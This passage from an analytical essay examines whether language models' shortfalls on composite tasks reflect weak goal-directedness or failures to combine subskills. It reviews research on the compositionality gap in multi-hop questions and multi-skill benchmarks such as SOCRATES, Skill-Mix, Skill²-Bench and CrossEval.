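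A factor of 0.75 may also make the loss sound more dramatic than it is, because small declines in every subskill can produce it. If each of the five subskills falls from 95% alone to just under 90% inside the composite task, the score falls from 77% to 58%. The factor therefore need not mean that the model leaves a quarter of its ability unused or fails at a quarter of the joins between subskills. The score also falls to 58% if four subskills stay at 95% and one drops to 71%, so the composite score alone can't distinguish a small decline in every subskill from a large decline in one.

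The two factors may also depend on each other. More effort can improve joining, since a model that writes down and checks its intermediate results is less likely to mix them up. Suppose *a* is 0.90 and *j* is 0.83, and the model then starts making a full effort. If *j* doesn't change, the score rises from 58% to about 64%. If the extra checking also raises *j* to 0.95, the score rises to about 74%. An experimenter who saw the larger gain might attribute nearly the whole shortfall to low effort, when much of it came from joins that go wrong unless the model checks them.

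The dependence can also go the other way, with poor joining reducing effort. Rereading a block helps little if the model will confuse the blocks afterwards, so a model that learned in training where extra work improves results might do less of it. If so, there is no single way to divide the shortfall between effort and joining, just as there is no single way to divide a rectangle's area between its width and height.

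### If the model is trying but cannot combine

Suppose someone showed that the last row of the table is correct, so the model applies all its ability and its whole shortfall comes from combining subskills. Is the model then fully goal-directed?

Everitt and colleagues work out the full-use return from a list of "relevant capabilities", and the model's goal-directedness depends on whether composing is on that list. For the same model and data, if the list includes composing, the best available score is 58% and goal-directedness is 1. If the list has only the five subskills, the best available score is 77% and goal-directedness is 0.75 (taking the random score as zero).

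The case for putting composing on the list is that goal-directedness is supposed to be a propensity. If a model couldn't do better however hard it tried, lowering its score for that doesn't measure propensity. Everitt and colleagues already accept a version of this when they treat a failure to plan as something other than a lack of goal-directedness. It would be odd to excuse a model that doesn't know how the parts fit together but penalize one that knows and can't carry it out.

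Composing also looks like a capability because models may have to learn it separately from the basic skills, and can learn it badly. Liu and colleagues define a composite task as a chain of functions, each taking the previous one's output as its input. With 20 basic skills and five steps, there are 20^5, or 3.2 million, possible chains. No learner could practise each of them from scratch, so Liu and colleagues argue that a general system should learn the basic skills from simple examples and learn how to compose them from a few composite ones.

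The case against including composing in the prediction is that goal-directedness may already include a good part of it. Everitt and colleagues review the psychology of goal-directed behaviour and list among its hallmarks keeping behaviour consistent with the goal, focusing on relevant information and ignoring distractions. A model that gets halfway through building a tower and forgets which one it meant to build fails on all of these, but one could equally call that a composition failure. If every such lapse counts as missing capability, goal-directedness is reduced to something like willingness to keep working, and an easily distracted agent could get a perfect score.

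It is also doubtful that composing is one capability. *When Skills Fail to Compose* retrained each skill alongside other learned blocks, and the pairs then reached a median accuracy of 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on another. It then replaced the partner blocks with independently trained ones that performed the same operations. Every replacement scored at least 90% alone, but accuracy on the pairs fell to 12.7% and 0.5%. If the retraining had given the skills a general ability to work with others, the swap should not have mattered. These were small models with skills attached from outside as input vectors, so the result may not hold for skills that a large model learns in ordinary training. Still, it shows that how well a model composes on one task need not carry over to another.

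That matters because the prediction can become circular. Suppose a researcher agrees that composing is a capability but measures it on the composite task itself, the only task where it shows up. The model's composing rate comes out at 0.75, so its predicted score is 77% × 0.75 = 58%. This matches its actual score, so its goal-directedness is 1. The model in the first row of the table composes perfectly but doesn't use its full capability. It also scores 58%, so the researcher infers the same composing rate and again gets a goal-directedness of 1. This procedure would rate every model as fully goal-directed, regardless of its behavior.

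Leaving composing off the list gives a score that can vary, but it treats every failure to combine subskills as a lack of effort. To avoid both problems, a researcher needs more evidence about composing than the model's ordinary score on the task. The researcher could measure composing on other composite tasks that demand little effort, but this assumes that composing carries over between tasks, which the swapped blocks give some reason to doubt. Alternatively, the researcher could use the same task and independently vary the model's motivation to do well and the help it gets with combining subskills.

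I think we should count composing as a capability where such a measurement exists, because otherwise we would call a model unwilling when it fails at something it can't do. Where no such measurement exists, I would report both scores, 0.75 and 1, and explain why they differ.

### What it takes to have a capability

The dispute extends to the first premise of the inference, that the model has each subskill. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes that researchers usually credit a model with a capability because it does well on tasks that supposedly require it, and calls for agreed definitions of when a capability is absent, partly present or robustly present.

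One definition the paper considers ties a capability to a set of inputs. If a model estimates heights well when the prompt concerns a single block but poorly while building a tower, it has the capability for single-block prompts but not for tower building. Under another definition, a model can add if any circuit inside it can add, even when that circuit is inactive. A model with a good height-estimating circuit then has the full capability even while it builds a bad tower, and the shortfall is entirely a failure to apply that capability.

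The philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose defining a model's capabilities in terms of trying. Roughly, a model can do X if there are some conditions, such as a particular way of prompting, in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it tries. A model is trying to do X, in their sense, when being directed at X best explains its output, which requires no inner will. They suggest a behavioural test. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, its answer should change when the question becomes 24 + 34 and stay the same when the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. To assess a capability, the examiner discards outputs that fail the test and measures the success rate among the rest.

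On composite tasks, this test would separate a model that isn't attempting the task from one that attempts it and fails. It is less helpful with half-hearted attempts, because it gives a yes or no while goal-directedness is a matter of degree. Suppose a model has to split five blocks of known heights into two towers as close in height as possible, and it considers only four of the fifteen possible splits and names the best of those. Its answer will often change when the heights change and needn't change when the wording does, so it may well pass as trying. The examiner would then count its mistakes as a lack of ability.

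The account is generous because it requires success only under "some conditions." A model that fails to combine two facts when it has to answer at once, but succeeds when it can write out its reasoning, counts as able to combine them. *The Master Key Hypothesis* similarly distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. On either view, a model is capable of composing if a single prompt gets it to do so reliably. But this does not show that its ordinary failures come from a lack of motivation, since the successful prompt may have supplied a method that the model would never have found by trying harder.

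Harding and Sharadin suggest that training on human feedback mostly changes what a model tries to do, rather than what it can do. But they also consider training that works so well that no prompt could ever get the model to produce hate speech. It seems natural to say that this model has lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. One fix they mention is to say that a model has an ability only if the relevant action is practically available to it, meaning that it has a reasonable probability of taking that action.

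The same question arises for a model trained to be brief. If some prompt gets it to measure a block ten times, it has the ability but usually doesn't use it. If no prompt does, then on the repaired account the model may be unable to measure carefully, even though the shortfall began as a trained tendency to be brief.

### Whether there is a fact to measure

The score's dependence on a definition is consistent with Rajcic and Søgaard's argument that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a system fits a researcher's framework for modelling it, rather than a property the system has on its own. If people attribute goals because doing so helps predict behaviour, several attributions can be equally good in different contexts, and no further fact determines which is the real one.

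Part of their argument concerns how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it in under a certain number of minutes, and much of her play will fit both goals. They see no general way to tell which of two such goals an agent has. The same problem arises in the block task. A model that measures each block once and builds a decent tower is weakly directed toward building the tallest tower, but it may be fully directed toward building a tall tower in few steps. Everitt and colleagues avoid the choice by scoring only the goal in the prompt. This makes the score well defined, but the score then describes the model and that goal together.

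They also don't expect that examining a system's internals will settle the question. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify a network's task from its weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that many different arrangements of weights can implement the same goal. The experiment is weak evidence about language models, though, because it used very simple networks and looked only at raw weights, which are a worse place to look for a goal than a model's activity during a task.

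They draw a different view of goals from biology, citing a study in which mice learned the general structure of a task and tracked their progress through it without needing to represent the goal itself. If goal-directed behaviour often works this way, then moving through the steps in the right order is part of being goal-directed, and it makes little sense to factor out composing before measuring goal-directedness. That supports leaving composing off the list of capabilities, although a mouse tracking its progress through a task is quite different from a language model adding up tower heights.

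Rajcic and Søgaard still accept such measures as practical tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only where those assumptions are reasonable. For a score of 0.75, that means stating which subskills the researchers counted, how they combined them and what they took the goal to be.

Their argument works against anyone who reads 0.75 as a fact about the model alone. It is weaker against the distinction between the two explanations, because they imply different results under full effort. A model in the first row of the table would rise to 77%, and a model in the last row would stay at 58%. Researchers can agree on which of the two models they have even if they disagree about whether to call the second one fully goal-directed.

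## Multi-hop questions built from facts the model knows

On some composite tasks, a model's effort can hardly vary. To name the capital of the country where Machu Picchu is, a model needs to know that Machu Picchu is in Peru and that Peru's capital is Lima. If it has to answer immediately, it can't retry or check its work. If it knows both facts and still answers incorrectly, low effort probably isn't the reason.

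Researchers call this a two-hop question because it takes one step, or hop, from Machu Picchu to Peru and another from Peru to Lima. Peru is the bridge entity, the answer to the first hop and the input to the second. Multi-hop questions can chain more than two facts.

### Calculating the gap

The compositionality gap is a model's error rate on multi-hop questions whose sub-questions it answers correctly. The examiner asks each sub-question separately, sets aside every question with a wrong sub-answer, and counts how many of the remaining questions the model gets wrong. Here are invented results for eight questions.

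| Two-hop question | First hop | Second hop | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country where Machu Picchu stands | right | right | right |
| Capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands | right | right | right |
| Birth year of the author of *Emma* | right | right | right |
| Birth year of the director of *Jaws* | right | right | wrong |
| Currency of the country where Petra stands | right | right | wrong |
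| Capital of the country where Angkor Wat stands | wrong | right | right |
| Birth year of the author of *Middlemarch* | wrong | right | wrong |
| Birth year of the director of *Metropolis* | right | wrong | wrong |

The model answers both hops correctly in the first five rows but gets two of those five whole questions wrong, so the gap is 2/5, or 40%. It gets four of the eight whole questions wrong overall, but the errors in the last two rows aren't evidence about composition because the model is missing a fact in each.

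A compositional failure rate can be a share of all questions or only of wrong answers. If a model gets four of eight questions wrong and two of those errors are compositional failures, the rate is 25% of all questions but 50% of wrong answers. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, gave Google's Gemma-3-27B questions that required combining two documents, sometimes in different languages. They report that compositional failures accounted for up to 18% of the wrong answers, a figure from a test in which the question and both documents were in Chinese. When the languages differed, the share was 5–11%. The lower share doesn't mean the model combined facts better across languages, because the share also falls when other kinds of error become more common.

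In the sixth row, the model gets the whole question right without knowing the first hop. Meng and colleagues found many real cases of this. For Chinese questions with documents in mixed languages, Gemma failed the first sub-question in about a third of the cases where it answered the whole question correctly. The first document still contributed to those answers, so the model seems to have used information it couldn't report when asked directly. A subtask test can therefore miss a subskill the model has, which makes the predicted score too low.

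Real results can resemble the invented table. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three small models on 20 two-hop chains. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B answered all 40 sub-questions correctly but only 12 of the 20 whole questions, a gap of 40%. With a second wording, the gap was 30%. Google's Gemma-3-1B got 11 of the 20 questions right with each wording but only nine right with both, so its ability to combine the facts depended on the wording for some questions. These samples are small, and eight failures in 20 are compatible with a true failure rate from about 19% to 64%.

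The models' typical mistake was to answer with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. Giving this answer seems to save little work, since "Copenhagen" is hardly harder to write than "Denmark", although in an agent's transcript the same mistake would look like stopping halfway.

### From GPT-3 to the models of 2026

In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Ofir Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 models on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, such as who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a celebrity was born. The models often failed on questions whose hops they could answer separately. Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap.

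The gap also appears in models other than GPT-3 and on tasks other than trivia. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested 18 pairs of operations. Some pairs were factual, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birth year. Others had the model find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, or add 100 to a number and double the result. Depending on the pair, Meta's Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed the combined task on 20–100% of the examples where it could do both steps. Across the pairs, how often the model could do both steps did not correlate with how often it could also do the combined task.

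The prompts showed ten worked examples and then a new input, without describing the task. The model therefore had to infer both operations from pairs like "bogus" and "auténtico", which is harder than inferring one. Some failures may have occurred because the model didn't recognize the task.

The gap was generally smaller for larger models. On a sample of four pairs, it fell from 72% for the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% for the one with 405 billion, but did not shrink between 70 billion and 405 billion. In the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 family, the gap fell from 74% at 1 billion parameters to 49% at 32 billion.

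The problem persists in much newer models. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested large open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with their written reasoning switched off. The models answered 37–64% of two-hop questions for which they knew every fact, a gap of 36–63%. With four hops, they answered at most 12%. If a model joined two facts correctly 64% of the time and the joins were independent, it would answer 26% of four-hop questions, which have three joins. Even the best model scored lower than this, so independent errors at each join don't fully account for the drop.

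The same models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. Given chains of facts about invented names, mixed in with 16 decoy chains, they answered at least 94% of questions correctly at up to three hops. Their accuracy dropped sharply only on longer chains, and two of the three were at chance by six hops. So for these models, much of the difficulty is in combining facts from memory.

Smaller models can struggle even when the prompt contains every fact they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test made up of seven short sentences. Three give the birth years of three people, three each say that another person was born in the same year as one of them, and the last asks for the birth year of one of these other people. None of the models, which had up to 8 billion parameters and were trained on up to a trillion tokens of text, reliably beat the 33% that guessing would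 score.

Commercial models also fail some composite questions even when they can answer every part. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, on four-hop questions with four answer options. One question asks for a political party in the country of the playwright who wrote *Candida*. To answer it, the model has to identify the playwright as George Bernard Shaw and his country as Ireland, calculate that seven candidates can form 35 different three-member committees, and recall which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968. On questions where the models had answered all four sub-questions correctly, they chose the right final answer only about 60% of the time when they didn't write out their reasoning.

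Guessing distorts this figure in both directions. A model that can't combine the facts still has a one-in-four chance of picking the right option, which hides some failures. The sub-questions were also multiple choice, and GPT-5.4 got the last one right only 66% of the time. If it guessed evenly among the options whenever it didn't know, about one in six of those right answers were lucky guesses. Some apparent failures to combine facts would then be cases where the model didn't know one of the facts, which is the selection problem that repeated sampling reduces.

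### Memorized answers and other shortcuts

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without making both hops. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, which asks which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984, then that the United States hosted the Games that year. But it may have seen Johansson's name near "United States" so often that it links the two directly. It might also guess the United States because that is a common answer to questions about countries.

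For 85% of the 8,693 celebrity questions from the 2022 study, the celebrity and the answer appeared together in at least one document in one large public collection of training text. This was true of every question in some categories, including the capital of a celebrity's country.

To remove these shortcuts, they built SOCRATES, a test with 7,232 questions. They kept a question only if its subject and answer never appeared together in about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections. They also asked each question again without its subject, and excluded it for any model that still answered correctly. For example, they excluded a question if the model could name the right Olympic host when the question mentioned only the birth year of an unnamed person. Finally, they discarded replies in which the model wrote down the bridge entity before answering.

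GPT-4o could answer both hops of the remaining questions separately but combined them only 7.6% of the time. The rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 8.4%. Without the controls, success rates on a similar set of questions were about three times as high on average.

Shortcuts make models look better at composing than they are, so they can't account for the gap. If anything, the true gap is larger than simpler tests suggest. But shortcuts could partly explain why the gap falls in larger Llama models, since larger models have usually memorized more, including answers to whole questions. On SOCRATES, larger models beat smaller ones from the same family only slightly. For instance, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points.

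GPT-4o combined the facts 84.5% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5.7% of the time when it was a year. Yang and colleagues suspect that models see facts about countries together, or already combined, more often during training. GPT-4o's overall figure is so low because about 96% of the SOCRATES questions have a year as the bridge entity. On a test with mostly country questions, GPT-4o would have appeared to compose well.

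This makes it hard to assign a model a single rate of joining facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise describes earlier findings on two-hop failures as unstable across domains and settings. An examiner who uses a model's composition score on one kind of question to predict its performance on another could be wrong by nearly 80 points.

Models can sometimes combine facts that they have never seen together. Yang and colleagues studied OLMo 7B because its complete training data is public, which let them confirm that a question's subject and answer had never appeared in the same training sequence. The model learned both facts at some point in 110 cases, and in 13 of these it also answered the two-hop question correctly at some point. In 12 of those 13, it learned the separate facts before it could answer the two-hop question, as expected if it was combining them.

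### Facts invented for the experiment

Filtering can't guarantee that a commercial model never saw a particular answer. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They trained models on statements about fictional people, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Then they asked where Russ's spouse was born.

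The experiment used 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, both with and without written reasoning, so the models had plenty of practice at the task. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts, which they learned to recall perfectly. All four models, including GPT-4o, answered two-hop questions about these people well when they could write out the steps, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

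The researchers tested one possible mechanical reason for the failures. Information moves through a network's layers in order, so if the network stores the second fact in an earlier layer than the first, it finds the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact. If this were the only obstacle, the facts would be in the right order about half the time by luck, and the models would score around 50%. The researchers also trained the first facts into the early layers of a Llama model and the second facts into later ones, but accuracy without written reasoning remained close to chance.

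The models did better when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. Llama 3 8B could then answer some of the questions immediately. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, the researchers taught it that a fictional person's favorite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language or when it was released, without naming it.

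In these mixed tests, the model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. Multiplying these rates predicts about 64% accuracy on the two-hop questions, but the model scored roughly 20%, about a third of the prediction. Still, this is clear evidence that the model can compose facts internally, since it could not have memorized answers about people who don't exist.

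Balesni and colleagues warn that the complete failure with two invented facts may also be misleading, because models might store facts learned in brief fine-tuning differently from facts learned in pretraining. But they note that this wouldn't explain why models can combine an invented fact with a real one. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) also reports that models recall both facts but rarely combine them when the question is about a person left out of the two-hop training.

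### How much written reasoning recovers

Written reasoning lets a model write down the bridge entity and read it back. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps with questions about historical dates, such as putting four events in order. They counted a failure only if the model had answered consistently about every fact across several wordings and answered each sub-question correctly. Requiring consistency removed 15–44% of the cases that passed on the sub-questions alone.

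The table shows failure rates on questions whose parts the models could answer.

| Test | Brief or immediate answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o, two hops | 92% | 7% |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick, DeepSeek-V3 against R1 | 41% | 31% |
| Khandelwal and Pavlick, GPT-4o against o4-mini | 49% | 18% |
| Gu and colleagues, average of several models, four hops | about 40% | about 18% |
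| Yu and colleagues, Qwen3-8B, four facts | 57% | 29% |

The SOCRATES comparison tests the same model, GPT-4o, under two instructions, so the improvement must come from the writing. The other comparison is between GPT-4o and OpenAI's o4-mini, which was trained differently, and Khandelwal and Pavlick decline to say what caused o4-mini's improvement. They also limited the reasoning models to 2,000 tokens of reasoning, which may have cut some answers short.

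Written reasoning can also help a model answer the individual sub-questions. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the final sub-question rose from 66% to 80% when it reasoned in writing. Some of its improvement on whole questions may therefore come from answering that sub-question better rather than from combining the steps better.

The results from Yu and colleagues are the hardest to interpret, because their standard prompt already allowed one to four sentences of reasoning. Allowing Qwen3-8B up to about 16,000 tokens fixed 70–75% of its failures. The short answers followed an instruction to be concise, so they aren't evidence that the model would have made too little effort if left alone. The extra length also helped unevenly. With long reasoning, the model failed on only 4% of questions that asked it to rank events, but still failed on 53% of those that asked which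 events came after a given one.

Scoring explains some of the remaining failures. Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 apparent composition failures across their models and attributed 28% to scoring or formatting problems in answers whose reasoning was largely correct.

Meng and colleagues found that telling Gemma to think step by step only partly helped with the questions it had failed despite answering both sub-questions correctly. They then gave it the correct sub-questions in order, inserted its answer to the first into the second, and showed it both answers before asking the whole question again. Its average word overlap with the correct answer rose from 7% to 40%. That is still strangely low, since the answer to the second sub-question is also the answer to the whole question and the model only had to repeat it. Something other than combining facts, such as how it phrased its answers, was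 probably lowering the score too.

### What the gap implies about effort

The immediate-answer results are strong evidence that composition can fail without any lack of effort. A model might make more or less use of its computation within a single pass, so something like effort could still vary unobserved. But this would explain the results only if the model made less use of its computation specifically when a question combines two facts. Otherwise it should also do badly on the single hops, which it answers under the same restriction.

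Even a lack of motivation wouldn't explain the pattern of failures. GPT-4o succeeds about 15 times as often when the bridge is a country as when it is a year. It would be odd for its motivation to depend so much on the type of bridge, or for Llama's to depend on whether it learned two facts from the same document. These differences make much more sense if they reflect how the model learned and stored the facts.

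So joining skills adds difficulty in at least some tasks, contrary to what the inference to weak goal-directedness assumes. In the earlier formula, *j* can be far below 1 even when *a* can barely vary. A researcher who finds a shortfall therefore can't dismiss poor composition as an explanation just because there is no special evidence for it.

The conclusion that agents fail for the same reason is much less well supported. The models in Blocksworld, including GPT-4o, could write before every action, and GPT-4o failed on only 7% of the SOCRATES questions when it could write out its reasoning. The block heights were also in the text of the conversation, so the models didn't have to retrieve them from memory. In *ImplicitHop*, putting the facts in the prompt removed most of the failures on short chains, even without written reasoning.

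Results with smaller models are less reassuring. Yu and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model all the facts it needed and let it write a few sentences. It answered all the parts correctly for only 36 of the 165 questions, and it still failed on 89% of those 36. The questions involved invented family relationships, positions and numbers, and answering them is arguably closer to comparing towers than answering trivia is. Since the models tested on Blocksworld varied widely in ability, poor composition could explain more of the shortfall for some than for others.

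Small failure rates also compound when a task needs several combinations. If each of five independent combinations succeeds 93% of the time, all five succeed about 70% of the time, so an agent that writes out its reasoning but never corrects a mistake could still fall far short because of composition alone. However, the 93% comes from trivia questions, and results differed enormously between countries and years, which is a good reason not to assume the figure applies to towers.

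## Tests that require several skills in one answer

A two-hop question doesn't specify which facts to combine, so a wrong answer may mean that the model never recognised the steps. Other tests list the skills they require and need only a short answer, which leaves little tedious work for a model to skip. If models still do worse on the combined task than on the separate skills, low effort is a less plausible explanation than it was for the towers.

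### How Skill-Mix works

*SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether chatbots could show several language skills in one short text. It used 101 skills, such as using a metaphor, introducing a red herring or reasoning about how objects fall, and 100 topics, such as sewing, beekeeping and duelling. Every skill has a Wikipedia entry or listing, so it should have appeared in a model's training data.

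1. The examiner picks *k* skills and one topic at random.
2. The model gets a definition and an example of each skill, and writes a short text on the topic that shows all *k* of them.
3. The examiner asks the model to improve the text and keep it to at most *k* − 1 sentences.
4. A grading model awards one point for each skill, and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit.

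In one test, GPT-4 had to write about duelling while showing self-serving bias, a metaphor, everyday physics and a statistical syllogism (applying a rule that is usually true to a particular case). Its duellist called victory "as certain as an object's fall to the ground", claimed to be nimble like most renowned duellists, and said that only uneven ground could beat him. GPT-4 wrote four sentences instead of three, but corrected the length when asked to check. When the researchers took the four-skill test themselves, they averaged more than seven minutes per question.

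Random selection makes the test hard to pass by memorising. With 101 skills there are 5,050 pairs, about 167,000 sets of three, 4.1 million sets of four, 79 million sets of five and 1.27 billion sets of six. Each set can go with any of the 100 topics, so there are 127 billion possible six-skill tasks. For comparison, the researchers estimated that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains fewer than 50 billion sentences.

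Skill-Mix also estimates how often a task would already have an answer in a collection of 50 billion short passages. Leaving out the 17 most common skills, the average skill appears in at most 1.44% of passages and the average topic in at most 0.22%. If they appear independently, the expected number of passages with five given skills and a given topic is at most 0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50 billion, or about 0.07. At most 7% of five-skill tasks would then already have an answer, yet GPT-4 got full marks on 12%. For six-skill tasks, at most 0.1% would have one, and GPT-4 got full marks on 8%.

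The six-skill comparison is much safer than the five-skill one. GPT-4's training data is secret and may be larger than RedPajama. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) put the five-skill figure at 11% for a collection of 2 trillion tokens, which leaves almost no margin. Some skills may also occur together more often than chance would predict, and the Skill-Mix researchers checked this only for pairs.

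### Scores fall as the number of skills rises

The table shows how often the original models got full marks, with GPT-4 as the grader. The strictest version leaves out the common skills and gives no credit for a skill whose name appears in the text.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, strictest version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
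| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | – | – |
| Llama 2 7B | 5% | 0% | 0% | – | – |

Much of this decline follows from the product rule, since full marks require the model to show every requested skill. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed 75% of the requested skills on average when there were two, 59% when there were three, 54% when there were four and 51% when there were five. If it showed each skill independently at those rates, it would get full marks on 56%, 21%, 9% and 3% of the tasks, very close to its actual scores.

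What the product rule doesn't explain is why the share of skills shown drops from 75% to 51%. With perfect joining and constant effort, adding a fifth skill shouldn't make the first four harder to show. GPT-4's share fell much less, from 96% with two skills to 84% with six. (A text that is off topic, incoherent or too long gets no credit on this measure, so those faults contribute to the drop.)

### The nearest test of current models

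No one appears to have published Skill-Mix scores for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. The closest substitute is Skill²-Bench, from *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Its tasks have two to ten steps, and each step requires a skill from a different field than the step before. A model might derive a mathematical result and then use it to plan a schedule. The researchers compared these tasks with multi-step questions that use only one skill.

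| Model | One skill at a time | Mixed skills | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% | 5.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29.9% | 19.9% | 10.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.4% | 15.8% | 12.6 |

These are averages over five fields, and each step is scored separately, so a long task doesn't score badly just because every step has to succeed. Part of the drop could still come from early mistakes, because later steps use earlier answers. The losses are also uneven. GPT-5.5 lost almost 14 points on planning and nothing on coding.

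Models most often failed by reusing the previous step's skill and form of answer when the next step needed something else. The model is still doing work in these cases, but the wrong kind, so the failure doesn't look much like a lack of effort.

He and colleagues also measured how hard it is to switch between particular skills. They divided Claude Opus 4.7's average accuracy on two skills tested separately by its accuracy on two-step tasks that use one skill after the other, after adding 0.1 to both figures. If the model averages 80% separately and 70% in sequence, the result is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.13. A value above 1 means switching lowers accuracy, and the value can change when the order of the skills is reversed.

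Nearly all the models did worse on tasks with harder switches between skills. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 62% on the third of tasks with the easiest switches and 55% on the third with the hardest, while Opus 4.7 fell from 72% to 69%. If effort caused this drop, it would have to depend on the order of the skills. The easy and hard tasks may also use different skills, so switching may not explain the whole difference.

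### Models can learn to combine skills

Zhao and colleagues asked whether small models could improve on Skill-Mix by learning from examples. GPT-4 wrote the training texts, and the researchers kept 13,957 that had earned full marks for showing one, two or three skills. The texts with two or three skills drew only on 53 literary and rhetorical ones. The other 48 skills, which included logic, physical knowledge and reasoning about other minds, appeared only in single-skill texts.

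The table shows how often Llama 2 13B got full marks on those 48 skills after different kinds of training.

| Training texts | 1 skill | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| One skill each | 87% | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| One or two skills | 95% | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| One, two or three skills | 96% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |

The model had never seen these skills combined, and no training text showed more than three skills. Mistral 7B improved more. With the fullest training, its score rose from 8% to 49% with three skills, from 1% to 26% with four, and from 1% to 13% with five.

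GPT-4 both wrote the training texts and graded the results, and its grades might have been biased towards models that wrote like it, so the researchers had Claude 3 Opus regrade the Llama results on all 101 skills. By Claude's grades, the three-skill score rose from 7% before training to 57% after, a larger gain than GPT-4's grades had shown.

The model trained only on single skills is a useful control because it improves at individual skills without practice at combining them. On the 53 literary and rhetorical skills, this training raised Llama's single-skill score from 52% to 87%, but its score on pairs went from 17% to 15%.

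To judge the size of that shortfall, we need a predicted score for pairs. Multiplying 87% by itself gives 76%, but these scores count the best of three attempts. If the attempts are independent and the skills are equally hard, a model that succeeds at least once in three attempts 87% of the time succeeds on any one attempt 49% of the time. It would show both skills on 24% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts 57% of the time. A fair prediction is therefore between 57% and 76%, far above the actual 15%. The length limit was one sentence for both single skills and pairs.

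Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models trained on combinations learned a "meta-skill" of composing. This fits the view that composition is a separate ability, since the Llama model gained little from better single skills and a lot from practice at combining them.

But every training text satisfied every demand in its prompt, so the model may have learned a simpler habit of going through the list and leaving nothing out. That habit would carry over to new skills and longer lists just as well as an ability to compose skills would. The single-skill control doesn't rule this out, because single-skill texts could hardly teach the habit. A better control would be to train a model on lists of unrelated demands, such as three separate questions to answer in one reply, and then test it on Skill-Mix.

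Learning to cover the whole list can't fully explain the results, however, because large shortfalls remained after training. Llama scored 96% on single skills, so the same calculation predicts full marks on 33–82% of five-skill tasks, but it achieved them on only 2%. Either it still left out demands after training on thousands of examples that satisfied them all, or it tried to meet them and couldn't.

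### When two capabilities meet

Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Law of the Weakest Link*, tested combinations of much broader capabilities. Their benchmark, CrossEval, has 100 prompts for each of seven capabilities, including reasoning, coding and image recognition, and 100 for each of seven pairs, such as coding with reasoning. GPT-4o graded the answers using reference answers that human experts had rated, and the researchers converted the grades to a scale from 1 to 100.

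The analysis focused on 58 cases, across 17 models, in which a model's scores on the two separate capabilities differed by more than three points. In 38 of them, the score on the pair was lower than on either capability alone. In the other 20, it lay between the two but closer to the weaker one. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, scored 56.8 on reasoning, 51.0 on image recognition and 49.9 on prompts that needed both. Average scores were 65.7 for single capabilities and 58.7 for pairs.

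A paired score below both single-capability scores is weak evidence of a composition failure. As with the product rule, a model that combines two capabilities perfectly can still score below the weaker one. More importantly, most of the paired prompts differ from the single-capability prompts. The researchers tried to keep the difficulty the same, but a question that needs both long documents and code may still be harder.

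Two of the pairs avoid this second problem because their prompts are Spanish translations of the English reasoning and image prompts. Switching to Spanish lowered reasoning scores by only 1.6 points on average across the 17 models, and five models scored higher. For image prompts, the average drop was 0.6 points across 12 models. These figures suggest that much of the overall seven-point gap comes from harder questions, although understanding a question in Spanish may be an unusually easy skill to add.

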